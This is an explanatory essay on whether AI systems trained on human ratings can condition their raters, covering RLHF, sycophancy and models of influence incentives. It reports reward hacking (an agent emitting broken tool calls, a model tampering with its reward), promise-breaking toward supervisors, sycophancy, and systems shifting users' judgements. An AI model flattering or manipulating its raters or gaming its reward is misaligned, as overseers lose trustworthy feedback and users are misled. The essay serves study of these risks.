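# Can a trained AI system condition its overseers? Operant conditioning and feedback loops between AI systems and the people who rate them

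## What it means for a trained system to condition its overseers

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of a behaviour make it more or less frequent. B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who did most to develop the idea, studied it with rats and pigeons in a box where pressing a bar or pecking a disc released food. People usually describe the experimenter as conditioning the rat, but in an old joke one rat tells another that they have conditioned the experimenter, because he drops in a pellet each time they press the bar.

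Lattal (2020), in *Wit, Wisdom, and Principles of Psychology*, traced the joke to a 1950 cartoon in the *Jester of Columbia*, Columbia University's humour magazine. Its creators were two undergraduates who both took an introductory psychology course there with a compulsory rat laboratory. Lattal suspects they were mocking the lab work, but also credits them with noticing that control of behaviour can be reciprocal. The rat's version fits the facts about as well as the experimenter's, because pellets make the rat press more and its reliable pressing gives the experimenter a reason to keep filling the dispenser.

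Developers now train many AI systems on human approval. People rate a system's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more common. As with the cartoon, we can ask whether the system's outputs change what the raters approve of, and if so, whether that is conditioning. Here, a rater is anyone whose judgement helps to train a system. Overseers include raters and everyone else responsible for judging or correcting the system, such as the staff who decide whether to release it.

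### Operant conditioning

A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. Whether something is a reinforcer depends entirely on this effect. In an example from Macmillan's textbook chapter *Skinner's Experiments*, a heat lamp can reinforce a cold meerkat's behaviour but not an overheated child's.

Reinforcement is positive when it adds something and negative when it takes something unpleasant away. LOUIS's *Operant Conditioning*, a chapter in an open textbook, includes an example of each. A programme in Dallas used positive reinforcement by paying second-graders two dollars for every book they read and passed a short quiz on. A car that beeps until the driver fastens the seatbelt uses negative reinforcement, since buckling up ends the noise. (Punishment, by contrast, makes a behaviour less frequent.) Both examples rest on a contingency, in which the consequence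 comes if the behaviour occurs and is less likely otherwise. If the Dallas children had received two dollars whether or not they read, the money would have given them no reason to read.

Often the behaviour a trainer wants never occurs by itself, so there is nothing to reinforce. Shaping solves this by rewarding successive steps towards that behaviour. Parents who want a child to tidy his room can reward him first for putting away one toy, then only for five, then only for nearly everything, and finally only for the whole room.

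Reinforcement need not follow every response. On an intermittent schedule, only some responses are rewarded, as with a slot machine. Behaviour takes longer to build up this way but lasts longer once the rewards stop. Extinction, the fading of a behaviour that no longer brings its reinforcer, happens quickly after continuous reinforcement. For example, someone stops putting money into a normally reliable candy machine after it keeps the money twice in a row. By contrast, a pigeon that has learned to expect food only rarely and unpredictably may peck 150,000 times without getting any, according to Macmillan.

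The LOUIS textbook classes praise as a secondary reinforcer for people, which gets its power from its link with affection, and a chatbot can produce any amount of it. Two parties can also reinforce each other without meaning to. In Macmillan's example, a boy whines for a lift to the mall until his father gives in. The father's attention reinforces the whining, and the end of the whining reinforces giving in. Each has trained the other, so the boy will probably whine more and the father will probably give in sooner. This is a better everyday model for the question about AI than the rat is, because it has no experimenter.

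### How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps, which developers repeat.

The starting point is a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Its current tendency to produce one output or another in a given situation is its policy. Developers draw outputs from the policy and ask people to rate them, often by picking the better of two. Casper and colleagues write a rating as

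$$y = f(H, x, \epsilon)$$

where $x$ is the output or pair of outputs, $H$ is the human and $\epsilon$ is random noise.

Next the developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an output. It gives each output $x$ a score $r(x)$. When the data are choices between pairs, a common recipe treats the probability that a person picks output A over output B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

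When A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person chooses A is one half, and it gets closer to one the further A's score is above B's. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The reward model is used because it can score far more outputs than any staff could read.

In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its outputs score higher on average, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. People then rate some of the changed policy's outputs, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this step for ChatGPT as making higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI's score combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.

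The likeness to conditioning is easy to see in one direction, from people to model. The notation leaves out the other direction. The $H$ in the first formula has no index for the round, so the person rating the tenth round is assumed to judge just as they did in the first. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their framework departs from reality in several ways, and this simplification is convenient if people's standards stay the same. But if exposure to the first nine rounds has changed those standards, the formula misrepresents how the person judges the tenth.

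Who $H$ is varies too. Much of the data comes from paid annotators, who follow guidelines written by the developer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes them as working inside managed production systems, often through crowdwork or contracting, and lists training, pay and task design among the things that affect the quality of their labels.

Ordinary users also supply feedback by leaving reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned one such reaction into a reward model. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold on a reply to give it a heart. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one, so the researchers assembled a million examples with the share of hearts raised to 10%. A classifier was trained to estimate how likely a reply was to earn a heart, based on the reply and up to ten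 turns of the conversation before it. The researchers used that estimate as one of three scores in training, along with scores for helpfulness and safety. The hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bonded with the AI, so they didn't evenly represent what people use a chatbot for. Users also often left a heart as a warm goodbye.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that user feedback costs companies nothing and could allow continuous training. If a chatbot can condition any of its raters, users seem more likely candidates than annotators. An annotator is often judging replies to somebody else's request, for a wage that does not depend on how pleasant the replies are. A user reads replies about their own work and worries, perhaps from the same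 assistant every day.

### The four links

Suppose a woman shows drafts of her short stories to an AI assistant and taps thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its comments. Four things have to be true for the assistant to condition her and for that conditioning to affect the assistant in turn.

1. Some outputs please raters apart from quality. Comments that open with praise give her a lift, whether or not the advice below is any good.
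2. The pleasure follows their approval or use. She gets the praise when she brings the assistant a draft, or more of it once she has approved of earlier praise, and less of it otherwise.
3. Their later judgements change. In spring she would have given a blunt and accurate list of faults a thumbs-up. By autumn she expects praise, the same list strikes her as cold, and she marks it down.
4. The changed judgements enter training. The developer uses her autumn ratings for the next reward model, blunt lists score a little lower, and the next version of the assistant praises a little more.

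More praise then leads back to the first link. Any of the four links can fail. If the assistant praises every draft whatever she taps, nothing rewards the tapping, although the praise may still reward coming back. If the developer never trains on her reactions, her taste may shift without changing the assistant. Timing is also a problem because her ratings change the model, if at all, long after she gives them.

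One woman's ratings hardly matter among those of many thousands of users. Errors that differ from person to person tend to average out, but a shift that many raters share does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes the same point about working conditions, which can move the aggregate, and with it the learned reward, when raters share them, even if every rater labels independently. The fourth link therefore requires many users to drift in the same direction.

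The assistant's habit in this example is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a person where an accurate answer would not. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI counted validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as part of the problem, as well as compliments.

### Exploited bias and rater change

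Sycophancy can grow in training without any change in the raters, if the system learns to satisfy a bias they already had, such as a weakness for praise. This is exploited bias. It requires only that some outputs please raters for reasons other than quality and that the ratings are used in training.

Biases of this sort are common enough that a table in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tendencies to find longer answers more helpful and to prefer a fluent wrong answer. Casper and colleagues describe a case that involved no language or flattery. Researchers trained a robotic hand in a three-dimensional simulation to grasp an object, using ratings from people who saw flat images. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because the viewers could not tell the difference on a flat image, and this limitation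 stayed the same throughout training.

The other explanation is rater change, in which exposure to the system alters how a rater judges later outputs. Establishing this third link requires an account of what would have happened otherwise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence by comparing how a person's evaluations develop under the system with how they would have developed had the system done nothing. The woman's standards might have changed anyway, because she joined a writing group or grew tired of rating. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has an entry for annotator drift, a change in labels over time, but observing drift doesn't show which of these causes produced it.

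A convincing test would have the same people judge the same outputs before and after using the system, and compare them with similar people who never used it. Few data sets allow this comparison. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) discusses the common complaint that a chatbot has got worse, and distinguishes a change in the service from a change in its users' standards. Evidence that standards have changed is scarce because most records of how people judge AI come from a single point in time, from systems that were changing, or from people who knew which system they were judging.

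Rater change is also broader than conditioning. The woman might mark down blunt comments because she has grown used to another style, without being rewarded for anything she did, or because the assistant argued her out of her old view. Both cases would involve the third link without the second. Rater change isn't always harmful either. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, where influencing people may be the main reason to have the system. If the assistant teaches the woman to spot a weak ending, her ratings will change and improve.

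To say that a rater's standard changed is to assume that there was one to begin with, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) disputes. On its account, people form a judgement from the cues and options in front of them, whereas the field has assumed that a rating measures something stable. If this is right, the woman's spring and autumn verdicts could differ because the page looked different or because a warmer reply appeared alongside. I think the distinction still holds, but we can attribute the difference to exposure only if the cues were the same on both occasions.

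### No intention on either side

None of the four links requires a plan. The policy update raises the probability of outputs that scored well, so if praise scores well, the model produces more of it. This happens whether or not the model represents the woman or her future tastes. "Preferred outputs" therefore means the outputs a policy tends to produce, and does not imply that the system wants anything. The woman need not notice that her ratings have shifted, just as the father of the whining boy did not intend to teach him to whine.

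Carroll and colleagues describe an example in which the training objective alone leads an assistant to influence the user who rates it. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about health brought higher satisfaction than holding her to her resolution. The assistant therefore soothes her worries, and she keeps eating badly and ends up satisfied. Her final rating is sincere, but she might have found it appalling when she made the request.

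Researchers worry about a system conditioning its raters because developers take rising ratings as evidence that the system is getting better. If the raters' standard moves with the system, rising ratings are no longer evidence of improvement. When training has only exploited a bias the raters already had, the same raters can still notice the problem if they look again with more time or better information, but raters whose standard has moved may confirm their original score.

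## Where the comparison with operant conditioning holds and where it fails

### People reinforcing the model

In the direction from people to model, the comparison holds up well. In its simplest form, the reinforcement learning step changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with output $y$, $R$ is that output's score, $b$ is a typical score and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. An output that scores above $b$ becomes more probable, and one that scores below it becomes less so. This is reinforcement in Skinner's sense, and it has a contingency, because the change depends on what the model produced.

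Animal trainers and model trainers also share some problems. *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a neuroscientist with 20 years' experience training rats and mice, gives the example of an animal that gets its treat at the end of a long trial and cannot tell which of its actions earned it. Trainers therefore mark the correct action with a click or beep as it happens. A thumbs-up on a whole reply is just as ambiguous, so the essay suggests marking the passage where the model went right or wrong.

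Delaying a reward weakens its effect on an animal, but the model's training formula doesn't include time. The training program stores each prompt, output and score together, so a score can arrive a month late and still strengthen the output it belongs to, provided the model has not changed much in between. Repetition doesn't weaken the effect of scores either, whereas food does little for an animal that has just eaten.

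The comparison also fails on extinction, the fading of a learned behavior once its consequences stop. A dog that has learned not to jump up at people will start again if nobody enforces the rule at home. A released model keeps its learned behavior when the ratings stop, because its weights generally stay fixed. The neuroscientist first assumed that each user's feedback kept changing the weights, and corrected the essay after readers objected.

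### The difficulty with timing and contingency

That correction matters a great deal to whether the assistant can condition the people who rate it. Suppose the woman with the short stories taps thumbs-up on a warm comment. The developer pools her rating with everyone else's and, some weeks later, releases a warmer assistant to all its users. For the release to reinforce her approval, it would have to make her approve more often.

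According to *Information, certainty, and learning* (Harris and Gallistel, 2026), researchers broadly agree that such learning is faster when the outcome closely follows the action, the pairings are well spaced, and the outcome comes reliably after the action but not otherwise.

Even a short delay before a reward can greatly reduce how often an animal responds. *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes* describes an experiment in which rats pressed a lever for rewards, and the delay before each reward grew by half a second after every fourth one. At a delay of two seconds, the rats pressed less than half as often as before, and at longer delays they pressed about a fifth as often as rats with no delay. Nearly all of them started pressing again once the delay was back to a second or less.

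People cope better with delay, but it still affects them. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* reports a motor-skill study in which people rewarded after one second improved throughout training. Those who waited six seconds improved quickly at first, but levelled off early and retained less overnight. The paper also cautions against treating this as a universal limit, because delays do less harm when people know how long an effect should take. An annotator who knows that ratings shape the next model could therefore connect the two by reasoning.

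Knowing about the connection does not make it any stronger, though. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of contingency as

$$\Delta P = P(O \mid A) - P(O \mid \lnot A)$$

which is the probability of the outcome $O$ after the action $A$, minus its probability without the action. If food comes only when a rat presses the bar, and always does then, $\Delta P$ is one. Now suppose that a million taps together raise the share of comments that open with praise from 50% to 60%. The average tap contributes one ten-millionth, so that is roughly $\Delta P$ for the woman's tap. Had she left the button alone, she would have received practically the same assistant.

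The woman gets pleasant comments every day, at the same rate whether or not she tapped in March, and this is a worse problem than the delay. In the pigeon experiments that Harris and Gallistel review, a longer wait for food did not slow learning if the time between feedings grew in proportion. Their own experiment, with 14 groups of rats, found a similar pattern. Learning depended on how much more often food came after the signal than at other times, and when the two rates were equal, the birds learned nothing from the signal. These were Pavlovian experiments, in which food follows a signal whatever the animal does, so they apply to approval only by analogy.

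Experimenters can weaken a learned response by continuing to deliver the reward whether or not the subject performs the action. *Effect of non-instructed instrumental contingency of monetary reward and positive affect* notes that the action then becomes less frequent. Batch training also gives raters a reward that doesn't depend on what they did, because the improved or more flattering model goes to those who approved, those who disapproved and those who never rated anything.

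### What the model can reinforce

Other behaviours do have immediate consequences. When the woman pastes in a draft, she gets a pleasing comment within seconds, which she would not have got if she had stayed away. The comment can reinforce both opening the app and asking in a particular way. If "what works in this story?" brings warmer replies than "what is wrong with it?", she may gradually stop asking the second question.

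Both habits can affect training, although neither is a rating. Returning does so mostly because people who come back supply more of the data, unless the developer trains directly on how much people use the product. Prompts affect training when the developer learns from whole conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to do this without ratings. It compares the model's original reply with what the model would have done had it already seen the user's next message, and trains the model towards the latter.

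A user's acceptance of an output can also be used in training. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes agents that learn from purchases and from the instructions shoppers give along the way. But the goods themselves reinforce buying, and that may have little to do with how pleasant the agent was.

For a paid annotator, the most likely reinforcer is relief from tedious work. Suppose an annotator has to compare two long answers about tax law. Checking the sources would take twenty minutes, while choosing the more fluent answer finishes the task at once. Avoiding the tedious check negatively reinforces the hasty choice, which then enters training as a rating. The model contributes to this conditioning only to the extent that some of its answers make a hasty choice easier. If every answer were equally tedious to check, the conditioning would come from the job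 rather than the model.

Users of coding agents face a similar choice between checking actions and approving them unchecked. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, used to ask for approval of each action by default. New users turned this off completely in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Relief from having to click to approve each action could explain the rise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that users came to trust the agent more, and that they set up the product to suit a preference for independence. The figures fit these explanations equally well.

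Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace these approvals on several of the company's plans. In Anthropic's tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. This could be because people had learned to approve commands without looking, or because the commands were hard to judge.

Companies can also learn from consequences. A company decides alone what to release, and its metrics change within days or hours, so the contingency between its actions and their consequences is much stronger than any single rater's. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding agent that gets a new checkpoint, or saved version of its weights, every five hours, based on how people use the current one. According to daily.dev's summary, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the agent's edits survived 2.28% more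 often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Such figures can reinforce the practice of releasing whatever the metrics favour, even when the metrics are misleading. A release determines which behaviour users react to next, and usually which model the next round of training starts from, although it is not itself a rating. Composer also learned to avoid negative scores by emitting broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

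### Loops within a conversation and loops through training

The difficulty with timing and contingency arises because training updates arrive late and go to everyone. Within a single conversation, a user's approval can change the chatbot's replies within seconds and for her alone, because each reply depends on all the text before it. If the woman writes "thank you, that was just the encouragement I needed", the next comment will probably be more encouraging, although no weight has changed.

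This loop normally ends with the conversation, but memory can extend it. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps a numerical profile of each user and adjusts it after every turn. In the user's messages, words such as "incorrect" and "redo" score −1, and words such as "thanks" and "continue" score up to +1. The system moves the profile towards the memories used for its last reply if the score is above the user's running average, and away from them if it is below.

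Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that people who use such assistants respond to something their own past behaviour helped to create, so the chatbot a user faces at interaction 500 is meaningfully different from the one at interaction 10. The paper is conceptual and has no data of its own. It makes a good case that the assistant changes, but whether the user's standards also change remains open.

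Some researchers want to go further and change the weights for each user. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains a personal agent during use on its user's corrections, repeated questions and explicit feedback. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) notes that personal agents' policies otherwise stay frozen, and proposes collecting experience during the day and updating the weights between sessions. If designs like these become common, a user's approval will change that user's own agent within hours, and most of the difficulty will disappear. Cursor's five-hour cycle removes only the delay, because a programmer who keeps one of Composer's edits still shares the resulting update with every other customer.

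The two kinds of loop can also combine. Each assistant might reward its own user for approving of a certain style, and the developer might then pool the conversations and train the next shared model on them. Raters would then not have to wait weeks for a reward. The private loops would have to push in the same direction, however. That is plausible for praise, because most people like it, but much less plausible for tastes that vary from person to person.

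Even so, the assistant may have reinforced only the act of saying thank you. In work on verbal conditioning, psychologists have used small signs of approval to change what people say, but a person can say thank you more often without changing what they consider good.

### Other reasons why ratings change

If the woman's ratings of blunt comments fall between spring and autumn, the best single test for conditioning would be to compare her with a second rater who sees the same comments at the same times, but whose approval has no effect on them. If both raters' scores fall equally, exposure to the comments was enough to cause the change. If only hers fall, the cause was probably that the comments depended on her approval.

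Her ratings could have fallen for several other reasons, and each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | What would have happened | What would separate it from conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Praise has lost its effect through repetition, so only very warm comments still seem warm | The partner shows it too, and it wears off after some weeks away |
| Mere exposure | She has come to like the style she sees most | People who only read the comments, and never respond, drift as much |
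| Persuasion | The assistant convinced her that encouragement makes better writers | Reading the argument once is enough, and a good rebuttal reverses the change |
| Fatigue | She has stopped reading closely by the end of a session | Rest restores her ratings, and careless judgements affect every style |
| Learning to judge better | She has noticed that the blunt comments were often wrong | Her ratings move closer to those of good editors who never used the assistant |
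| A change in who rates | Users who like blunt comments have left | The average falls while no individual's ratings change |

Average approval can also rise because the mix of raters changes, which is easy to overlook. If 100 users approve of 80% of flattering comments, another 100 approve of 40%, and all rate equally often, the average is 60%. If half of the second group leave, the average rises to about 67%, even though no one has changed their mind. The developer's next reward model will then score flattery a little higher, and more of the second group may leave. This feedback loop works through training and doesn't require any individual rater to change, although reinforcement may still help explain who stays.

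Removing the contingency after people have formed the habit would be a weaker test. Someone who acts for the sake of an outcome should stop once the outcome no longer depends on the action, but an established habit can continue anyway. Comparing the two groups from their first day is safer.

More than one of these explanations can also apply at once. Pleasing comments might reinforce the woman's daily visits, and the visits might then change her taste through mere exposure. In that case, the assistant would have conditioned her visits but not her judgement, though her ratings would still shift.

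### Does training make a system seek reward?

Nothing described so far requires the model to want anything. But textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward, and a system that wanted approval would have a reason to influence the people who give it.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, disputed this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). On his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, each press strengthens the robot's computations about trash and cans. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it has no reason to seize the button, because no earlier reward strengthened button-seeking.

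TurnTrout argues that selecting systems for high reward need not eventually produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, for example, training also favours heading for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that care about fitness above all. Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms reach the policy with the most reward, but TurnTrout argues that they assume far more exploration than any real system could survive.

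The same writer has also objected to comparisons with people who are paid to do something. People already want money, whereas a model at first is only changed by reward, without wanting it. Conditioning a person therefore differs from conditioning a model. The woman liked praise before she opened the app, so an assistant can exploit an existing want.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* contains a challenge to TurnTrout's thesis based on meta-learning, in which training produces a model that itself learns as it runs. TurnTrout has also given up one of the original arguments, which was that a system knows nothing about reward early in training, so thoughts about reward could not be among the first to grow stronger. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* concedes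 this but still predicts that ordinary training will not turn a system into one that pursues the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence, it cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required.

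A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning can make a policy chase a payoff displayed on screen and do worse at its actual task, even in areas outside its training.

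These results make it hard to maintain that training never produces behaviour aimed at reward. They do not quite refute TurnTrout's prediction, which concerns systems that tamper with the reward signal or deceive whoever assigns it. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which a model can do without changing the grader. Their graders were also programs that scored code, so flattery could not change what they rewarded.

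The dispute matters less than it might seem for the loop between systems and raters. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the principle that a pattern inside a model gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets the pattern selected. A system that seeks reward and a collection of narrow habits both meet this condition.

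The habit of opening with praise could therefore spread partly because it makes blunt comments seem cold to users. Nothing in the model represents that effect, just as a plant has no plan to spread its seeds by bearing sweet fruit. Mallen and Shlegeris add that developers also select when they test a model and decide whether to deploy it, so staff whose own tastes have shifted could help the habit spread.

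This kind of selection favors habits that raise scores now, such as praise. A habit that lowered scores at first and raised them only after raters had changed would not spread unless training gave credit for later scores, which depends on the training horizon.

A system that did seek approval would also behave differently from one with only a habit of praise. The habit should appear in any conversation that resembles those in training, while an approval-seeker's flattery should depend on whether it believes anyone is rating it and what it believes they like. Højmark and colleagues' method could in principle test for this difference, with human raters in place of the code grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also discusses systems that seek influence over their own future deployment. Such a system might have reason to change its raters deliberately. Monitors that search a model's reasoning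 for such plans could catch it, but they would find no such plans in a model that had only acquired the habit of praise.

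## Mathematical models of a system that can change its raters

How much of the future counts towards a system's score partly determines whether training favours a habit that raises the score only after raters have changed. Researchers have studied this with small mathematical models, most of which have a handful of states and rewards chosen for illustration. They can use these models to identify training objectives that would give a higher score to a system that shifts people's judgements. Such objectives have an influence incentive. The models cannot be used to measure how far real people's judgements move.

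### Raters whose judgement can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats its problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. The reward function never changes, which leaves no room for a rater whose standards shift. Carroll and colleagues replaced it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process is a tuple

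$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

with these parts:

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the system.
- $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
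- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to a step.

For the woman who shows her short stories to an assistant, the state includes her draft, the action is the assistant's comment, and $\theta$ is how she judges comments at the time. Her spring and autumn selves may score the same blunt comment differently, so "maximise her total reward" no longer has a single meaning. Someone has to decide whose score counts. The real-time objective scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that step:

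$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count. The initial-reward objective uses $\theta_0$, the initial cognitive state, for every step. Carroll and colleagues compare the real-time objective to recommenders that learn from clicks as they come in. A developer who trains a reward model once and then optimises against it is closer to using the initial-reward objective.

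In their main example, the system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone at each step. In his natural state, Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. Showing him theories at all $H$ steps therefore earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$ in real-time reward.

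| Horizon | Influence Bob at every step | Leave him alone, at 0 a step | Leave him alone, at 10 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 | 100 |

Influence pays once the horizon exceeds two steps, whether an undisturbed step is worth 0 or 10. (Ten is the value in a second example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.)

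A defender of the real-time objective could say that if Bob really does get 100 from every later theory, perhaps converting him is right. Carroll and colleagues answer that this adds up scores from two states of mind as if they were on a common scale, which is a contested assumption. Scoring the first exposure more harshly would not protect Bob either. If an undisturbed step is worth 0 and Bob gives the first exposure −1,000, converting him still produces a higher total whenever the horizon exceeds eleven steps, and the converted Bob could raise his own scores to offset the harsh one.

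Under the initial-reward objective, the best policy leaves Bob alone if developers learned his judgement before anyone converted him to conspiracy theories. If they learned it afterwards, the best policy is to keep him a conspiracy theorist and convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because the converted Bob would confirm that he likes the theories.

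Scoring by the person's initial judgement also does not guarantee that the person stays the same. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to become a poet. The assistant encourages him because doing so scores well by that ambition. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10, but the objective ignores these later scores. The change in Derek is a side effect of giving him what he asked for, but it still counts as influence under Carroll and colleagues' comparison with inaction.

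### How far ahead training looks

A short horizon prevents some influence, though not necessarily all of it. It rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out. When influence works faster, the horizon may still end before the system makes up the score it loses by exerting it. Converting Bob, for example, brings no net gain within two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a result about long horizons for cases with two cognitive states, no chance events and a change that nobody can undo. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after the change than it could ever earn without it, the real-time objective has an influence incentive at a sufficiently long horizon. Even a small advantage is enough, because the system only needs more steps to make up the lost score.

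But some influence raises scores immediately and does its damage later. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a misleading headline earns a high score at once but disillusions the user, so later recommendations score lower. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses the headline, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. They add that longer horizons could also reward other kinds of influence, such as fostering addictive habits that take many steps to build.

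The better choice can also switch more than once as the horizon grows. Suppose that leaving a person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing them loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7, falling by one each step. Influence earns the higher total at horizons of 6 to 15 steps and at no others. A developer who tested this system at horizons of 5 and 20 would wrongly conclude that the horizon made no difference.

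For language models, influence within a single rated answer is harder to deal with. People normally rate an answer after reading it, so their score reflects the state of mind it left them in. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken standard RLHF to a final-reward objective, which scores everything by the person's last cognitive state. Under that objective, the system is rewarded for converting Bob even at a horizon of one, because it shows him a single theory and he gives his score after he has been converted. Similarly, an answer can flatter or overawe the rater who then scores it. Scoring each answer separately removes the reward for influencing raters gradually over many answers, but not the reward for influencing them within one.

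### Whose judgement should count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each fails in at least one of their examples, either by rewarding influence the person would object to or by ruling out almost everything useful.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converting Bob pays over three steps or more |
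| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converting Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It locks in early judgements, and can leave Derek unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people judge better, and still encourages Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must not alter how their judgement develops | Often little is left except doing nothing |
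| Myopic reward | The person's at the present step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it can move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version's: all must find the system at least as good as inaction | Where the versions disagree strongly, only inaction may qualify |

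ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, comes closest to a safeguard. It considers only policies that every version of the person finds at least as good as inaction, and picks one that cannot be made better for one version without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version welcomes. No such influence is possible in Bob's case, so the system does nothing.

Doing nothing seems right for Bob, but Diana's case shows why it is hard to make that a rule. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and dislikes being nudged to exercise. Once the system has nudged her, she feels energetic and is glad of it. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. An objective based only on their scores must treat them alike, so distinguishing them takes a moral judgement about which changes are legitimate.

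The comparison also assumes that the developer knows every version's scores and how each action changes the person. Carroll and colleagues argue that this makes their conclusion stronger, since the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. The comparison further assumes that it is clear what inaction would be. In Bob's case, inaction is one of the two buttons, but the woman with the short stories might otherwise have used another company's assistant, which could also have changed her taste.

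### Incentives that a training method hides

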